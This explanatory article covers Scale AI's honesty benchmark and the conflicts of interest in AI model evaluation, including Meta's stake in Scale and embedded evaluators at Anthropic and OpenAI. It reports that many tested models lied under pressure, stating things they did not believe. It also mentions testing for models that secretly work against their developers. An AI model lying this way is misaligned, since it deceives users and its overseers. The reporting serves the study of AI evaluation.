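A second language model extracts the relevant claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A model that believes the rate is 4% and says so under pressure is honest but wrong. Refusals, vague answers and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies.

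The way the team collected the 1,500 examples reflects Scale's data-labeling business. Software-written prompts were poor and repetitive, so people wrote the ones that put models under pressure. Contributors had to pass a quiz and could do only three tasks before someone reviewed their work. Auditors later sampled a tenth of the finished tasks to keep errors below 5%. The team published 1,000 examples and held back 500.

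Lying was common among the 30 models tested. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was plainly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The second correlation may partly reflect the scoring. Smaller models contradict themselves more often when asked neutral questions, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, so larger models have more chances to be scored as lying. Still, the results provide no evidence that scale alone makes models honest.

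It is debatable whether all of this counts as lying. A lie requires an intent to deceive, and Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it in the model. When a user asks for a misleading press statement and the model writes one, some people would call the model obedient and the user dishonest, though the statement misleads its readers either way. A follow-up test partly answers this objection. The researchers released GPT-4o from its role and asked whether its responses had been truthful, and its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

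A simple instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models slightly, by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Adjusting the models' internal activity during training raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Other researchers' papers, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), have since used the benchmark to test similar methods.

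## Can a supplier to the labs judge their models neutrally?

Scale ranks models built by companies that buy its data, which raises four worries. Scale might favor the labs that pay it. Its labelers might unintentionally favor models they helped to train. Meta might get better treatment than its rivals because it owns almost half of Scale. And Meta might learn through Scale what those rivals are building. Such a leak would not affect the accuracy of Scale's leaderboards, but Scale seems to have lost more business over fear of one than over doubts about its scores.

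### Income from the labs being ranked

Scale could help a customer without falsifying scores, through its choice of which skills to test. For example, a company that has sold a lab thousands of coding examples could launch a coding leaderboard. Bansal and Maini (2025) make this argument in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, with Scale as their main example. They point out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it ranked their models. They add that small developers could lose out because they can't afford to influence an evaluator.

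Scale's incentive to favor a customer is weaker than it looks. *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Scale claimed to serve "every leading large language model", and a firm that sells to all the big labs can't favor one without treating the others unfairly. Scale also has a reason to write hard tests, which needn't help any particular lab, because it sells the data that labs use to fix the weaknesses those tests expose. Neither point protects a developer that buys nothing from Scale.

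### When the same people train and grade

Shared labelers are a subtler problem, because they can be honest and still favor a model that learned from them what a good answer looks like.

The test questions can overlap with the training data too. Bansal and Maini cite Google's Gemma models, whose developers trained them on Chatbot Arena conversations to raise their scores there. When the same people write training tasks and test questions, the new questions can resemble the old tasks, and SEAL's rule about earlier exposure doesn't prevent this.

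To measure the effect of shared taste, Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies that act in good faith and leak nothing. GPT-4o played the staff of one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of the other. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so neither company's staff was clearly more competent. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had done better. The paper reports 803 votes from each judge:

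| Judge | Votes for the copy trained by GPT-4o | Votes for the copy trained by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini then calculate a "self-bias" for each judge. They take the extra votes a copy received from the model that trained it and divide them by all the votes it received from both judges:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.9%

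Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.5%

These two findings describe the same 93 votes. Each judge voted 803 times, so every vote that GPT-4o's copy lost when Claude was judging went to Claude's copy. The percentages differ only because Claude's copy was more popular overall, which makes 93 a smaller share of its total. The difference is therefore not evidence for Bansal and Maini's suggestion that the two models may judge differently.

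The experiment shows only that the two judges disagreed by 11.6 percentage points. The gap is much too large to be chance, and it goes in the direction one would expect if judges favor the copies they trained, but it doesn't show which judge was biased. If Claude's copy really was better 61% of the time, Claude judged fairly and GPT-4o overrated its own copy. If the two copies were equally good, GPT-4o was fair and Claude wasn't. The judges may also have applied different criteria. A third judge that had trained neither copy would have helped, but the experiment didn't include one.

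A disagreement of this size would matter on a leaderboard, whatever its cause. Bansal and Maini converted the votes to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The copies were 7 points apart when GPT-4o judged and 81 points apart when Claude did. Changing the judge changed each copy's rating by 44 points, and people boast online about leads of 5 to 20 points.

It is less clear how far the result applies to Scale, because the experiment used no human labelers. Thousands of people have more varied tastes than a single model that writes 10,000 answers and then judges the results, although shared instructions make people's judgments more alike. Bansal and Maini also cite a finding that language models recognize and favor their own writing, a tendency that may be weaker in people.

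The closest evidence from human labelers is OpenAI's check on InstructGPT with a second group of labelers. The result was mildly encouraging, but the check would not have detected a preference shared across a vendor's entire workforce.

Bansal and Maini also note that they saw no such effect in SEAL's rankings at the time. It is unlikely in some of Scale's tests, such as those with math problems, because the correct answer doesn't depend on a grader's taste. The risk is greatest where people judge open-ended answers.

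Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators explain their methods and publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their dealings with the developers they rank. They also suggest barriers between departments, like those that financial firms must maintain, and a varied group of independent judges. Their most drastic proposal is that organizations that help train models shouldn't evaluate them at all.

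Disclosure would let readers take Scale's income from the labs into account, but it wouldn't change the graders' taste. Separating departments would help with taste only if the separation applied to labelers as well as managers. Scale could partly do this by using graders who have never worked on its training data, and by publishing how often they disagree with graders who have.

### Meta buys 49%

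Meta announced in June 2025 that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hire Alexandr Wang to work on "superintelligence". Wang took a small group of Scale's employees with him and stayed on Scale's board. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the stake carries no votes and describes Wang as both Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer.

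Meta has no votes, so it can't elect Scale's directors, but this safeguard is limited. Scale expected the deal to "substantially expand" its business with Meta, so Meta can still influence Scale as a customer. The chair of Scale's board is also responsible for making Meta's models better than the others that Scale ranks.

Scale defended itself by saying it would remain an independent company. Paul Vogel, its incoming finance chief, told Estrada that Scale is "model agnostic", meaning it can help customers use whichever models they choose. That policy makes sense for a business that sells applications, but it doesn't guarantee that Scale's rankings are fair.

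Bansal and Maini wrote before the deal, so their reassuring remark about SEAL doesn't cover favoritism toward Meta. One could look for it by comparing how Meta's models rank on Scale's leaderboards with how they rank elsewhere. They do well elsewhere. Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 third on September 2, 2026, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). On October 6 the same model ranked fourth on an index from another testing firm, Vals AI, whose page *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* showed only the best model from each lab.

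A high place for Meta on one of Scale's boards would therefore not prove favoritism, and neither would a difference of one or two places between indexes. Counted by lab rather than by model, Meta was second on one index and fourth on the other about five weeks later, after Google had released a stronger model. Convincing evidence of favoritism would be a Meta model that repeatedly beat rivals on Scale's boards but lost to the same versions of those rivals everywhere else.

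### Why customers left

Within days of the deal, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. OpenAI then confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported concern that Meta might gain insight into its rivals' AI development. A data supplier does see much of that development. If a lab orders thousands of difficult tax law problems, the supplier can guess which skills the lab wants in its next model, and perhaps where the current one is weak.

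Leaving Scale also does more to prevent leaks than to address the other three worries. Scale can test any publicly available model, whether or not the developer buys its data, so a lab that cancels its orders stays on the leaderboards. If Scale did favor paying customers, leaving would make the lab's position worse. The labs had also tolerated Scale's double role for at least a year before Meta's investment, so it seems unlikely that they suddenly became worried about graders' taste.

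OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson told Metz that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had been winding down the relationship before Meta invested. The spokesperson said OpenAI had decided over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Forbes had already reported that the work had been shrinking for months, which supports OpenAI's timeline, even though a company in its position might well say this to avoid a quarrel.

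On the other hand, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had signaled just after the deal that the company meant to keep working with Scale, saying, "We don't want to ice the ecosystem." Perhaps OpenAI had intended to keep a small contract and the deal ended it, or perhaps Friar was just being polite. Meta's investment probably hastened OpenAI's exit but wasn't the main cause. Google's most likely motive was fear of leaks, though its reasons are known only secondhand.

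The departures also made the worry about income more serious. A supplier with many competing customers has to treat them evenly, but Scale now has fewer such customers, and an evaluator that depends on one lab is in a weaker position than one that depends on five. According to Estrada, Scale's chief executive, Francis deSouza, spoke in December 2026 of deepening its work with the leading labs, so Meta may not be the only one left.

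### Scale's work for governments

Some governments have trusted Scale anyway. In February 2025, Scale announced that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as the first outside company to evaluate models on the institute's behalf. Meta invested in Scale that June, and the Trump administration renamed and reorganized the institute the same month, so the choice is poor evidence of how the US government sees Scale now.

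Singapore's collaboration with Scale is better evidence, because its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) announced it in July 2026, when Meta's stake was public knowledge. Their first product, a test of legal reasoning called SG-LegalClarify, followed in November. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 1,100 questions by legal professionals who know Singapore law. Of these, 760 leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as a question about the penalty for speeding that doesn't give the speed or the type of vehicle. Each incomplete question also has a complete version, for 1,860 scenarios in all, and models can ask a simulated user for the missing facts.

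The 19 models did only moderately well. The best met 69.8% of the mandatory grading criteria without web search and 77.8% with it. Without search, models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. Models with search reached the right legal conclusion only 55.6% of the time, even when they had asked about every missing fact.

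This kind of test suits an evaluator with conflicts of interest fairly well. Lawyers wrote 12,546 grading criteria in advance, which leaves less room for taste than a vote between two answers. A panel of three AI models applies the criteria, so one model's bias toward its own style has less effect, though the panel could still share a bias. Scale plans to publish some of the questions, which outsiders will be able to check. A government deciding whether to trust any chatbot with legal questions also cares more about how well chatbots perform overall than about which lab ranks first.

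Singapore may have valued Scale's supply of experts and its experience with benchmarks more than its neutrality. Sehwag's post, a company announcement, doesn't discuss Meta's stake.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in other organizations as "embedded" evaluators, who work on site and examine material that a public leaderboard can't cover, such as training records and unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It also said that independent evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially. Scale would have trouble meeting that standard if it evaluated Meta, because although Meta holds equity in Scale rather than the reverse, Scale clearly depends on Meta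 financially.

METR comes much closer to neutrality. It relies mainly on donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free computing from the labs through access to their models. At Anthropic, its team of six also uses company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

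An evaluator that takes no money from a lab isn't necessarily free to publish everything it finds. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing, but readers still had to take much of the argument on trust.

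Scale's position is nearly the reverse. It presumably doesn't need permission to publish scores for models anyone can use, but it has far closer financial ties to the labs. Readers have to trust Scale as well, because its best tests are secret.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

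Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

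Critics think these arrangements are too weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow access and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges has a point, but METR did disclose the ties, much as Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose their income.

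Some of the new evaluators have commercial ties that look more like Scale's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that a shared fund or governments should pay for such work, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet.

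Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.
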